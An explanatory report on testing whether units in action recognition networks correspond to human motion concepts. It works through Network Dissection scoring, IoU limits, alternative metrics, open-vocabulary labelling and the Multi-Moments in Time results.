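# Do units in action recognition networks correspond to human motion concepts, and how can this be tested?

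## Action recognition networks, their units and the three questions

Action recognition is the task of naming what happens in a video clip, such as "surfing", "opening" or "pouring". Neural networks do this by turning the clip's pixel values into a score for every action on a fixed list and returning the action with the highest score. They compute layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the scores, and researchers have tried to find out what those numbers stand for. *Multi-Moments in Time* (Monfort, Pan and colleagues, 2019) attached a word to nearly all of the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of one network. Many of the words were verbs, such as "jogging", "crawling" and "surfing". Whether the network contains detectors of human movement depends on what a unit is, what the training labels recorded and what the verbs mean.

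### From a clip to a label

Take a clip of a hand opening a drawer. To the network it is a block of numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel of every frame. A convolutional network processes the block with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights: the network lays it over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, then shifts the filter along and repeats. In an image network the grid spans height and width. In a 3D convolutional network it also spans a few consecutive frames. For a filter three frames deep and three pixels on a side, the output at time *t* and position (*x*, *y*) is

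$$a(t,x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j,k} w_{c,i,j,k}\; v_c(t+i,\,x+j,\,y+k)\Big)$$

where $v_c$ is the value in colour channel $c$, the $w$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $i$, $j$ and $k$ each run over −1, 0 and 1. The whole block of outputs that one filter produces is a channel, and a channel is what researchers mean by a unit in such a network. The unit's activation is the number at each place and time in that block.

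The time dimension allows a unit to respond to movement. If a filter has weights of −1 throughout its first frame, 0 in the middle one and +1 in the last (and $b$ is zero), its output is zero wherever nothing changes and positive wherever the patch has brightened. But a filter need not work like this. One with identical weights in every frame responds to the average of the frames, and its output is the same if they run backwards. The filters in I3D, the 3D network introduced in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017), start out this way when the network is initialized with weights from an image classifier. Carreira and Zisserman copied each *N*×*N* image filter *N* times along the time axis and divided the weights by *N*, so that a video made of one repeated photograph gives the same response as the photograph. Training on real video then changes the weights, and one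 has to measure how many units end up sensitive to movement.

Later layers apply further filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so a deep unit depends on a larger piece of the clip. I3D trains on snippets of 64 frames, about two and a half seconds, at 224 by 224 pixels. Near its output, a unit can in theory depend on 99 frames and 539 by 539 pixels, which is more than the entire snippet. The grid of activations also gets coarser, and by the last layers each unit has 8×7×7 activations, a seven-by-seven map at each of eight time steps. The network averages these over space, computes a weighted sum of the units for each action on the list, and averages that sum over time to get the action's score. For the drawer clip, "opening" should get the highest score.

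An older design, the two-stream network, averages the predictions of two image networks. One receives a single frame, and the other receives a stack of optical flow maps, which record how far each pixel appears to move from one frame to the next. I3D still benefited from a second stream for flow, which raised its accuracy on the Kinetics dataset from 71.1% to 74.2%.

A video transformer instead cuts the clip into small space-time patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token. For example, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, a 16-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels becomes 8×14×14 = 1,568 tokens. In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each token a weighted average of information from the others, with weights that the network computes from the tokens themselves. The token over the drawer handle late in the clip can therefore include information about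 what was at the same spot a second earlier. A final step turns the tokens into action scores.

A unit in a transformer is one coordinate of the token, say number 300 of 768, and it again has one activation for each place and time. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, work with a more general object, the direction. If $r_j(V)$ is the token at position *j* for video *V*, the activation of a direction *w* is

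$$\phi_w(V,j)=w\cdot r_j(V)$$

that is, a weighted sum of the coordinates. A single unit is the special case where *w* has one nonzero weight. The definition carries over to convolutional networks, with the values of all the channels at one place and time in the role of the token. There are endlessly many directions, and one way to pick out candidates for a label is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

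In both designs, each activation corresponds to a position in the video but also depends on other parts of the video. Li and colleagues point out that attention makes every token a function of the whole clip. A bright spot on an activation map therefore does not identify which frames produced it.

### What the labels record

What a network learns depends on what is required to predict its training labels correctly, and this differs considerably among the three datasets that matter most here.

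Kinetics, a dataset from the AI company DeepMind, consists of YouTube clips of about ten seconds. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes the first edition, which had 306,245 clips in 400 classes of human action. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 2020 edition had 700 classes, with an average of 926 clips each. To build the first edition, Kay and colleagues searched for videos by title, ran still-image classifiers over the frames to find where the action probably happened, and made a clip from the five seconds on either side. Crowd workers then answered whether they could see a human performing the named action, and a clip needed three positive answers to be included. The label therefore records that people recognised the action somewhere in the clip, but not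 where, when or with what movement. If a clip shows someone texting while driving, it probably carries only one of the two labels that apply. Kay and colleagues were not much concerned about the use of image classifiers, since each clip contains hundreds of other frames. Still, the procedure favours clips with at least one frame that looks like a photograph of the action.

Moments in Time (Monfort, Andonian and colleagues, 2018, *Moments in Time Dataset*) has over a million three-second clips, each labelled with one of 339 common verbs. Here too, crowd workers confirmed the labels. The agent can be a person, an animal, an object or the weather, and sometimes the action is audible but not visible, such as clapping in the background. Multi-Moments in Time extends the dataset by allowing several verbs per clip.

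Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, started with labels and collected videos to match them. They gave workers a template such as "Moving [something] from left to right" and had them film it with objects of their own choosing. They worried that networks would "cheat" by inferring the action from the object or the position of the hand, so they grouped templates that differ only subtly and encouraged workers to film a whole group with the same object. Some groups include a pretended version, such as "Pretending to put [something] behind [something]". The second version of the dataset, Something-Something V2 (SSv2), has 220,847 videos in 174 categories.

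An image network that classifies frames separately and averages the results ignores the order of the frames, so its accuracy is a crude measure of how well a network can do without movement. The table compares such networks with video networks. The figures come from Carreira and Zisserman for Kinetics, from Monfort and colleagues for Moments in Time, and from Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018), in *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning*, for SSv2.

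| Dataset | Image network, averaged over frames | Video network |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics (400 classes) | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| Moments in Time | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| SSv2 | 17.6% | 51.2% |

The networks in each row differ in more than their access to temporal information, so the exact gaps mean little. Mahdisoltani and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on SSv2. They kept the same image network but replaced the averaging with a recurrent layer, which processes the frames in order, and accuracy rose from 17.6% to 31.7%. Even on SSv2, a single middle frame gave about 13% accuracy, far above the 0.6% expected from random guessing among 174 categories. The small gap on Moments in Time may mean that its verbs are easy to guess from stills, or that the video networks of 2018 made poor use of movement. A network given only optical flow reached 15.7% there, against 0.3% for chance, so movement carries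 information about the verbs.

### Action concepts and motion concepts

An action concept is a category people use to label what is done in a video. A motion concept is a property that needs more than one frame to define, such as speed or direction of movement. The same word can seem to name both, and a few cases show where the two differ.

Surfing involves a lot of movement, yet people can recognise it in a photograph from the person, the board and the wave. Mahdisoltani and colleagues make the same point about football, which a network can infer from a green field. A unit that matches "surfing" may therefore respond to breaking waves rather than to the surfer's movement.

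"Opening" is different because, as Monfort and colleagues note, its frames can show a closing when run in reverse, so the two classes may contain the same images in a different order. A network that pools its predictions over separate frames cannot distinguish opening from closing, as Carreira and Zisserman observe of a door. Appearance also doesn't help much across examples. Goyal and colleagues list doors, zippers, blinds, bags and mouths, which have little in common when they open except that parts move aside and uncover what was behind.

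"Burning" is an action concept in Moments in Time, but it involves no body. *Multi-Moments in Time* reports two units that matched it, one associated with smoke and one with flame. Flames flicker, so a unit for burning could in principle depend on change over time, but it would still not be a unit for human motion. Similarly, in the SSv2 class "Turning the camera left while filming [something]", the whole image moves but the object may not.

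Most action words fall between these cases. Kay and colleagues compared the two halves of a two-stream network class by class. The half that used optical flow was 5.3 times as accurate as the half that used ordinary frames for "rock scissors paper" and 3.1 times as accurate for "sword fighting", but the ratio was close to zero for "making a sandwich". Whether a network needs motion to recognize an action also depends on the other labels in the set. A basketball court and a ball may be enough to separate "dribbling basketball" from "playing violin", but Kay and colleagues note that one image may not be enough to distinguish dribbling from dunking.

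### Match, motion and use

Three separate questions about a labelled unit follow from all this.

- *Match*: does the unit's activation agree with the places and times where people have annotated the concept?
- *Motion*: is the thing it matches a movement, or only the objects and scenes that accompany the movement?
- *Use*: does the network's decision depend on the unit?

Unit 88 is an invented example from a network trained on Kinetics. Its activation is high around the board and the white water in surfing clips and low nearly everywhere else, and no other annotated concept fits it better, so "surfing" is an accurate label for it. Replacing each surfing clip with one of its frames, repeated for the full length, removes all motion but leaves unit 88 as active as before. The unit therefore responds to the board and the white water, and does not need motion. When unit 88 is set to zero and the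 original clips are run again, the network still returns "surfing" with practically the same scores, because the weight from unit 88 to the "surfing" score is close to zero and the score depends on other units. The network therefore does not use unit 88 to recognize surfing.

A unit that responds to leftward camera pans is a motion unit even if the list of annotated concepts has no entry for panning. Without that entry, the unit will get some other label or none. The network may also rely heavily on a unit that responds to something people have no word for.

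The usual labelling method, Network Dissection, names a unit after the concept whose annotated regions overlap most with the regions where the unit is most active. This bears on the question of match, but it can hardly settle the question of motion in the 2019 study, because annotators marked the action regions on single still frames. A heatmap of the important regions does not settle it either. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, point out that such a map makes it hard to see whether a region matters for its appearance or its movement. Li and colleagues call a feature static if it can be evaluated from a single frame, and temporal if its content necessarily derives from several.

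Different practical uses require different answers. One use is finding bias in the training data. In *Multi-Moments in Time*, the network associated "crawling" with babies because most of the crawling clips show babies, so a unit labelled "crawling" may well be a baby detector. A related use is explaining errors. Kay and colleagues found that their classifiers got many "crying" clips wrong when the person crying was not a baby. An engineer who wants to trace such errors to particular units must show that the units affect the score as well as match a concept. Editing a model is the most demanding use. Someone who wants a network to recognise surfing by the movement and not by the sea has to know which units respond to the sea and which of those affect the decision, since deleting a unit that doesn't, such as unit 88, would change nothing.

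## How a unit is scored against an annotated concept

To decide whether a unit matches "surfing", researchers measure how well its activation agrees with the places where people have marked surfing. *Multi-Moments in Time* bases its labels on a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced for image networks in *Network Dissection*. They treat each unit as if it were outlining one concept in a picture and measure how well its outline agrees with the one that people drew.

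### Network Dissection step by step

The method uses a trained network, without training it further, and a set of images in which people have marked concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one such set, Broden, which has 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, while most others mark individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Monfort and colleagues added still frames from videos, with boxes around the regions that matter most for recognizing an action.

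For a unit *k*, the procedure is:

1. Run every image *x* through the network and record the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$.
2. Take the activations at all places in all images together, and find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of them, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotation by interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
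5. For each concept *c*, compare the mask with the annotated pixels, $L_c(x)$, and compute the intersection over union given below.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that this IoU is above 0.04.

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Each unit has its own threshold, set so that every unit is active on the same share of pixels across the image set, whether its activations are large or small. Every unit is therefore active somewhere, even one that responds to nothing in particular.

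The formula adds up the pixels over all images before dividing, so a unit cannot get a high score from chance matches in a few images. The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as *c*. For example, if nobody labeled textures in a street photograph, a unit's activity there does not lower its score for a texture concept.

Scores just above the cut-off are common. Many units on MIT CSAIL's results page for one layer, *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, score between 0.04 and 0.08. For example, unit 164 is labelled "plant" with an IoU of 0.04, and unit 81 is labelled "water" with an IoU of 0.08. Even the example units that Bau and colleagues selected for their project page range only from 0.058 to 0.293.

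*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that it comes without a justification. Bau and colleagues do report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That is enough for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but less helpful for deciding whether a particular unit deserves its label.

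The other constant, the 0.5% threshold, affects which label a unit gets. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied it from 0.25% to 4%. At the higher values, more units got labels for colours and textures. A unit selective for paintings and another selective for horses were both labelled "brown". Zhou and colleagues chose a tight threshold because they wanted to find what a unit responds to selectively when it is most active.

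La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the highest activations give only a partial view, since the network also uses lower ones in its decisions. They divide a unit's non-zero activations into several ranges and find the best label for each range. A label can be a logical formula, such as "water OR river", but longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially.

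Bau and colleagues also checked their labels against human judgement, using only units for which people had already found a valid description. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network trained here to recognize places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. So the automatic labels are fairly good in late layers, at least for the patches where the unit is most active. The raters did not see places where the concept was present but the unit was inactive.

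### Why a perfect detector can score 0.15

Whether an IoU is high depends on how much of the image set the concept fills, and each action class fills very little. The action image set has 67,468 images and 549 classes, an average of about 123 images per class. Suppose surfing has that many images and its box covers 40% of each, which is not an extreme assumption. Surfing then fills about 0.07% of all pixels in the set.

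The unit, meanwhile, is active on 0.5% of the pixels, or 5,000 in every million. Monfort and colleagues state no constants of their own and refer to the original paper, so this example assumes that they kept both. If the 5,000 active pixels include all 729 surfing pixels, the IoU is

$$\frac{729}{5000}\approx 0.146$$

No surfing unit can score higher, because the threshold makes it active on almost seven times the area that surfing fills. In general, if a unit is active on a share *a* of the pixels and the concept fills a share *p*, the highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger.

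With *a* at 0.5%, a concept can reach the cut-off of 0.04 only if it fills between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels. An action class with 123 images falls below this range if its boxes cover less than about 11% of an image on average, which might well happen with small actions such as texting filmed from across a room. Colours are near the top of the range. Eleven colour names share all the pixels, so each fills about 9% on average, which limits its score to about 0.055. Increasing *a* raises that limit, which probably helps to explain why colours were so often the best-scoring concepts when Zhou and colleagues did this.

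Passing the cut-off takes much less than perfect detection. An overlap of 221 pixels per million is enough:

$$\frac{221}{5000+729-221}\approx 0.040$$

The unit then covers about 30% of the surfing area, but only about 4.4% of its active area is on surfing. The other 95.6% can be anywhere in the action images, perhaps on fountains, snow or white shirts. Even the perfect detector has 85% of its active area elsewhere. The low figure therefore comes partly from the method and partly from the unit, and the IoU alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

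The cut-off can also exclude a unit that fits part of an action very well. Suppose that a unit marks exactly the legs of every jogger, that the legs take up a quarter of the jogging box, and that "jogging" fills as many pixels as "surfing" does here. The overlap is 182 pixels per million and the IoU is 0.033, so the unit isn't labelled "jogging". Zhou and colleagues mention a similar bias for objects, where a unit for the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count.

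Ceilings also differ between categories, which affects the choice of the best label. Broden has 47 textures, and a texture label covers the whole image. If each texture image has one such label, an average texture fills about 2.1% of the pixels in those images, so its ceiling is about 0.24. A unit could cover all the surfing boxes in the action images and also respond to foam in the texture images. If 70% of its active area in the texture images is on "bubbly", its IoU for "bubbly" is about 0.154. That is higher than the 0.146 for "surfing", so the unit gets the texture label even though its IoU for "surfing" is at the ceiling.

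All of this assumes that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in each category's images, but the method fixes that share only over the whole set. A unit that is mostly active on textures would be active on less than 0.5% of the pixels in the action images, and its ceiling for a rare action would be higher than 0.146.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the top 1% of activations but keeps 0.04 as the cut-off. For the surfing example, this halves the highest possible IoU to 0.073, and a unit must cover 57% of the surfing area to pass, up from 30%. An IoU of 0.05 therefore means something different in the 2017 and 2020 papers.

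### Precision, recall and scores without a threshold

The two shares in the surfing example have standard names. *Precision* is the share of the unit's active area that lies on the concept, and *recall* is the share of the concept that the unit covers:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|L|}$$

The names of these measures vary between papers. La Rosa and colleagues call precision "activation coverage" and recall "detection accuracy". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, swap precision and recall by default because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation. In this report, the unit is always the detector of the concept.

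Either number is easy to raise on its own. A very broad label such as "outdoors" gives high precision for a surfing unit, and a very narrow one such as "surfing at sunset" may give high recall. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. It carries the same information as IoU, since

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

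As Oikarinen and colleagues note, this function always increases with IoU, so both scores rank the labels in the same order.

Two other scores don't require choosing a threshold and use the order of the activations instead. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that a random pixel inside the concept has a higher activation than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting as half. A unit unrelated to the concept gets about 0.5. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1, with both computed at each step as the threshold is lowered.

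*Correlation* (Pearson's) compares the activation at each pixel with a value of 1 inside the concept and 0 outside:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(a-\bar a)(c-\bar c)\big]}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where *a* is the activation, *c* is the concept value, the bars denote averages and the sigmas denote standard deviations. This score takes into account how strong the activations are as well as their order.

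The table gives all of these for the surfing example. The borderline unit just passes 0.04, and the perfect detector has its highest activations on exactly the surfing pixels. Calculating the two areas for the borderline unit also requires assuming that, when pixels are ranked by activation, the surfing pixels are randomly spread among the active pixels and among the rest. For simplicity, the correlation uses 1 for active pixels and 0 for inactive ones instead of the real activations.

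| Score | Borderline unit | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.044 | 0.146 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 1 |
| IoU | 0.040 | 0.146 |
| F1 | 0.077 | 0.25 |
| Correlation | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 1 |
| AUPRC | 0.015 | 1 |

The perfect detector has a perfect AUC and AUPRC, so its low IoU comes from the threshold, not the unit. The borderline unit has a moderately good AUC but a poor AUPRC. It ranks most non-surfing pixels low, which raises its AUC, but the small fraction it ranks at the top still greatly outnumbers the surfing pixels, which lowers its AUPRC. This is one reason to be careful with AUC for rare concepts.

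The scores can also disagree about real units. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in an image network for which "ocean" has an IoU of 0, although ocean pictures are among the images that activate the unit most. That ranking uses the unit's average activation over each image. The IoU can still be 0 if no location exceeds the threshold, or if the locations that do are all outside the area annotated as ocean.

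The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues has a milder case, a unit labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. Its peak activation alone separated pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The unit is a good sign that a picture contains an airplane, even though the region where it activates strongly overlaps poorly with the airplane.

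La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several scores together. For one of their scores, which measures more than overlap, they hide everything in an image except the labelled region, run the network again, and compare the unit's activations in the relevant range before and after. For a unit labelled "surfing", a large change would suggest that the unit depends on something outside the surfing box, such as the beach.

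### What changes for video

The IoU formula also works for video if the mask and the annotation are treated as sets of points (*t*, *x*, *y*) and their sizes as volumes. To score well, the unit then has to be active in the right place at the right time. Suppose it outlines a moving hand perfectly but half a second late, during an action that lasts one second. The overlap lasts half a second and the union one and a half, so the IoU for that clip is at most one third.

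Such delays are plausible. One time step in the last layers of I3D covers about a third of a second, and each activation there can depend on the whole snippet, so a unit may respond to an opening drawer before or after the frames in which the drawer moves. It is also hard for annotators to decide when "opening" begins and whether it continues once the drawer has stopped.

Most video datasets, including Kinetics and Moments in Time, have only clip-level labels. Treating the entire volume of the clip as the concept would give precise units low scores. For example, if the action lasts two seconds of a ten-second clip and takes up a quarter of the frame, it fills 5% of the volume, so a unit that is active on exactly that 5% gets an IoU of 0.05.

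The alternative is to reduce the unit's activations to one number per clip and compare that number with the clip's label. All the scores above then apply to clips instead of pixels, much as in the airplane test. The result depends on how one reduces the activations. Averaging over a three-second clip shrinks a response that lasts 0.3 seconds to a tenth of its size, which favours units that respond to things visible throughout, such as a beach. Taking the maximum keeps brief responses but discards all information about where and for how long the unit was active.

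Missing labels are a further problem for clips because they make correct responses look like errors. If a unit is strongly active on 100 clips, of which 80 contain laughing but only 40 are labeled as such, its measured precision is 40% instead of 80%. Monfort and colleagues acknowledge that they did not annotate every action in every video. When they scored one network's predictions on 8,761 videos, its accuracy was 23.0% with one correct label per video and 40.0% with all the labels that annotators had confirmed. Those figures are for the network's output, but a unit scored against the same labels would have the same problem.

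Labels for actions that are audible but not visible have the opposite effect, lowering the recall of a visual unit that works well.

Full annotation in space and time would solve the problems of location and timing, but it would not show that the unit responds to movement. Li and colleagues note that a feature may respond to an object being at certain positions and only correlate with the object's motion.

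### Names from vision-language models

Network Dissection can only return a concept that someone has put on the list. For example, Zhou and colleagues note that a unit might detect "the corner of a room", which isn't in Broden. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced hand annotation with a segmentation model, a network that outlines things in pictures. This extended the list to 1,825 concepts, but the list was still fixed.

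Open-vocabulary methods replace the annotations with a model that connects images and text. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, is an example. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. One runs a collection of unannotated images through the network and records the unit's activation on each. CLIP supplies a score $c_{t,i}$ for how well a phrase *t* fits image *i*, and the phrases can come from a very long word list. The unit's name is the phrase whose scores agree best with its activations. Oikarinen and colleagues give one measure of agreement that such methods use in some version:

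$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top images}}\Big[\log c_{t,i}-\lambda\log \bar c_t\Big]$$

where $\bar c_t$ is the phrase's average score over all images and λ is a constant that one has to choose. The first term favours phrases that fit the images with the highest activation. The second term lowers the score of phrases that fit nearly everything, such as "a photo".

Hernandez and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes each unit in free text and so doesn't need a word list. They evaluated it by comparing its descriptions with ones that people wrote after looking at the same unit's most activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, since it assumes that each unit has one correct description. A unit that responds to both smoke and fur has no single correct description, and neither does one that responds to a pattern without a name.

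*CoSy* (2024) evaluates free-text names by generating images from each name and comparing the unit's activation on them with its activation on other images. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the other images may also contain the concept, so the set of positive examples is incomplete. The scores that tolerate these gaps tend to favour names that are too specific.

These methods make units easy to name, but they assume that the vision-language model recognizes the concept in the images used. If CLIP mistakes any person on a beach for a surfer, a unit that responds to people on beaches will be named "surfing". The model's mistakes replace the annotators' mistakes and are harder to inspect. Like the raters in the 2017 study, methods that use only the most activating images miss cases where the concept is present but the unit is inactive.

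Motion poses a more basic problem because CLIP processes one image at a time. Like any network that treats frames separately, it cannot distinguish opening from closing, so it cannot be used to choose between those names for a unit, even if the unit responds to only one of them. A model that takes whole clips as input could in principle do better, but one would first have to show that it uses the order of the frames rather than identifying the action from a single frame.

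## What dissection found in action recognition networks

Broden, the original list of concepts for Network Dissection, includes no actions. In *Identifying Interpretable Action Concepts in Deep Networks* (2019), Ramakrishnan, Monfort and colleagues proposed adding them. Monfort and colleagues then described the procedure and results more fully in *Multi-Moments in Time*, which they revised in 2021. They wanted to find out what a network had learned about actions and what biases it had picked up from its training data.

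### How workers marked the actions

Monfort and colleagues took the centre frame of 500 randomly selected videos from each action class in Moments in Time, Kinetics and Something-Something. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then processed the frames in three stages:

1. They looked at a frame and answered whether an action from the source video's labels was visible in it. This stage had at least two rounds.
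2. They marked the regions that matter most for identifying the action. A frame could have several regions, and workers could skip a frame that had no useful ones. After several rounds, the researchers kept only the regions where different rounds overlapped.
3. They looked at the marked regions alone, cropped out of the frame, and confirmed that the action was present and recognizable.

This left 67,468 images in 549 classes. If each of those classes started with 500 frames, only about a quarter of the original 274,500 remained.

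The checks probably make the annotations fairly reliable, but they also favour actions that people can recognize without movement. A frame stays in the set only if workers recognize the action in the still and again in a crop of it. Surfing should pass easily. A worker shown a hand on a half-open drawer may accept the suggested label "opening", but another worker would probably accept "closing" for the same picture. The marked region would be the hand and the drawer in both cases, so a unit that matches one label would match the other.

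Workers also marked whatever identifies the action, which isn't always the part that moves. A worker asked about "preaching" might well include the podium. Because the regions are boxes, the pavement between a jogger's legs also counts as "jogging".

### The labels in the last block

The dissected network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional design whose layers form four blocks. Monfort and colleagues trained it on Multi-Moments in Time and labelled the 2,048 units of the last block three times, with different lists of concepts:

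| Label set | Concepts matched | Units labelled | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 185 | 1,351 | 66% |
| Action regions | 140 | 1,995 | 97% |
| Both | 211 | 2,023 | 99% |

The 211 concepts in the last row are 120 actions, 33 scenes, 26 objects, 26 textures, 5 parts of objects and 1 material. Monfort and colleagues conclude that an analysis that leaves out actions misses a large portion of the useful information about an action recognition network. Part of the increase comes from the longer list, since each added concept gives every unit another chance to pass the cut-off.

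Most units that pass with one list also pass with the other. About 1,323 units (1,351 + 1,995 − 2,023), almost two thirds of the block, match both an action and a Broden concept. The figure is approximate because each unit's activity threshold depends on the image set. The label for each of these units depends on which matching concept has the highest IoU. Adding actions also reduces the number of Broden concepts in the results from 185 to 91, even though the network is the same.

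Monfort and colleagues count 953 units whose main label changed when they added actions, but they do not say whether this includes units that had no label before. If it does, 281 units switched from a Broden concept to an action and 672 were newly labelled, so about 953 units have an action label. If it doesn't, the 672 newly labelled units are additional, and the total is about 1,625. Either way, there are on average 8 to 14 units for each of the 120 actions.

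Most actions on the list match no unit. With the action regions alone, only 140 of the 549 classes were the best label for any unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports a similar result for image networks, where only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. The low count may not mean much here, because the network's training labels covered 313 actions, so it never had to predict many of the 549. It is also hard for very small actions to reach an IoU of 0.04.

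One of the relabelled units is unit 2025. With Broden alone its best match was the texture "bubbly", and with actions added it became "surfing". An earlier version of the paper gives scores for two similar cases:

| Unit | Label from Broden | IoU | Label with actions added | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | potted plant | 0.06 | gardening | 0.15 |
| 290 | cracked | 0.10 | typing | 0.34 |

An IoU of 0.34 is high for this method, more than twice the 0.146 that a perfect detector could reach in the surfing example. So "typing" must fill more of the images than an average class does, or unit 290 must be active on less than 0.5% of the action images.

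But Monfort and colleagues attribute unit 290's old label to the ridges between the keys of a keyboard, which look like cracks, and not to moving fingers. The same ridges would also account for the new label, "typing", because frames of typing usually contain a keyboard. "Typing" is the better label in that it fits the unit's active regions more closely, and it can help an engineer decide where in the training data to look. It doesn't show that the unit would be any less active on a keyboard that nobody is touching.

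Monfort and colleagues also compared the four blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on the original Moments in Time. Action units appeared mainly in the last block. The network also had units for objects and scenes, although its training labels named only actions. Monfort and colleagues suggest that recognizing objects and scenes helps the network classify actions. That is plausible, but they initialized their 3D baseline with weights from a network trained to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If they did the same here, some object units may be left over from that training.

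The late appearance of action units also has at least two possible explanations that don't require the units to respond to movement. The last block is closest to the output, where the network has to separate the action classes, so one would expect units there to resemble those classes. Its activation maps are also the coarsest, and a coarse map may fit a large box around a person better than a detailed map does.

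### Burning, crawling and juggling

Two units with the same action label can respond to quite different things. Units 684 and 1417 are both labeled "burning", but the first responds to smoke and the second to flame. A search for the network's burning units would return both, and an engineer trying to find out why the network misses a fire without visible smoke couldn't tell them apart by the label alone.

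Just as the network associated "crawling" with babies, it appeared to associate "preaching" with a person standing behind a podium. Monfort and colleagues call this a common correlation in their dataset. A unit's action label therefore does little to show whether the unit detects the action or something that often appears with it. A unit for crawling and a unit for babies would be active in nearly the same regions of these images. Distinguishing them requires images of babies sitting still and adults crawling, but a dataset with this bias has few of either.

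In the earlier version of the paper, Monfort and colleagues traced one mistake back through the network. The network's top prediction for a picture of a woman with a red and white polka-dotted purse was "juggling". They set one unit of the last block to 1 and all others to 0, measured the resulting score for "juggling", and repeated this for every unit. (They used a similar procedure to see which actions a unit labelled "highway" supports.) The five units that raised the score most were labelled "juggling", which did not explain the error.

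They then went back one block and looked for the units that contributed most to those juggling units. These earlier units were labeled "dotted", "polka dotted" and "white". A heatmap of the regions important for the prediction also highlighted the purse. Perhaps the dots resemble balls in the air. Here, units labeled with an action depended on a dot pattern, and a still picture was enough to produce the prediction. This is a single error, so it is weak evidence of how the juggling units behave on real juggling, but nobody could have predicted it from the label "juggling" alone.

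### What still frames leave out

These results are limited mainly by the annotations, which come from single frames and so contain no speed or direction that a unit could match. A match with "surfing" shows only that the unit is active where surfing is visible in a photograph.

It is unclear whether the dissected network could respond to movement. Monfort and colleagues call it a ResNet-50, which was originally designed for single images, but they also trained an inflated 3D version. In the earlier version of the paper, this 3D network is the only visual network whose accuracy they report. They don't state which of the two they dissected, or how they fed still images to it. The juggling example uses a single picture, which may point to a 2D network, but a 3D network can also process a picture if the picture is repeated to form a clip.

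Whether the network was 2D or 3D, its labels describe responses that don't need movement. If it was 2D, none of its units can respond to movement, so all 120 action concepts are matches to appearance. If it was 3D, its units might respond to movement in a video, but the Broden images are photographs and contain none. A filter that responds only to change gives zero on a repeated photograph, apart from possible effects at the ends of the clip. A deep unit that combines such filters with others would still be active on some photographs, but only because of the other filters, so its label would describe only part of its behaviour.

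In principle, one could run the source clips for the action frames through the network and compare the activations at the middle of each clip with the boxes, which would let movement affect the result. But the boxes would still mark only where the action can be recognized in a still image, so a high score would not show whether movement made any difference.

These results don't show that the units ignore movement. If the network was 3D, unit 2025 could respond twice as strongly to a moving surfer as to a frozen picture of one. Dissection on stills would give it the same label whether or not it did.

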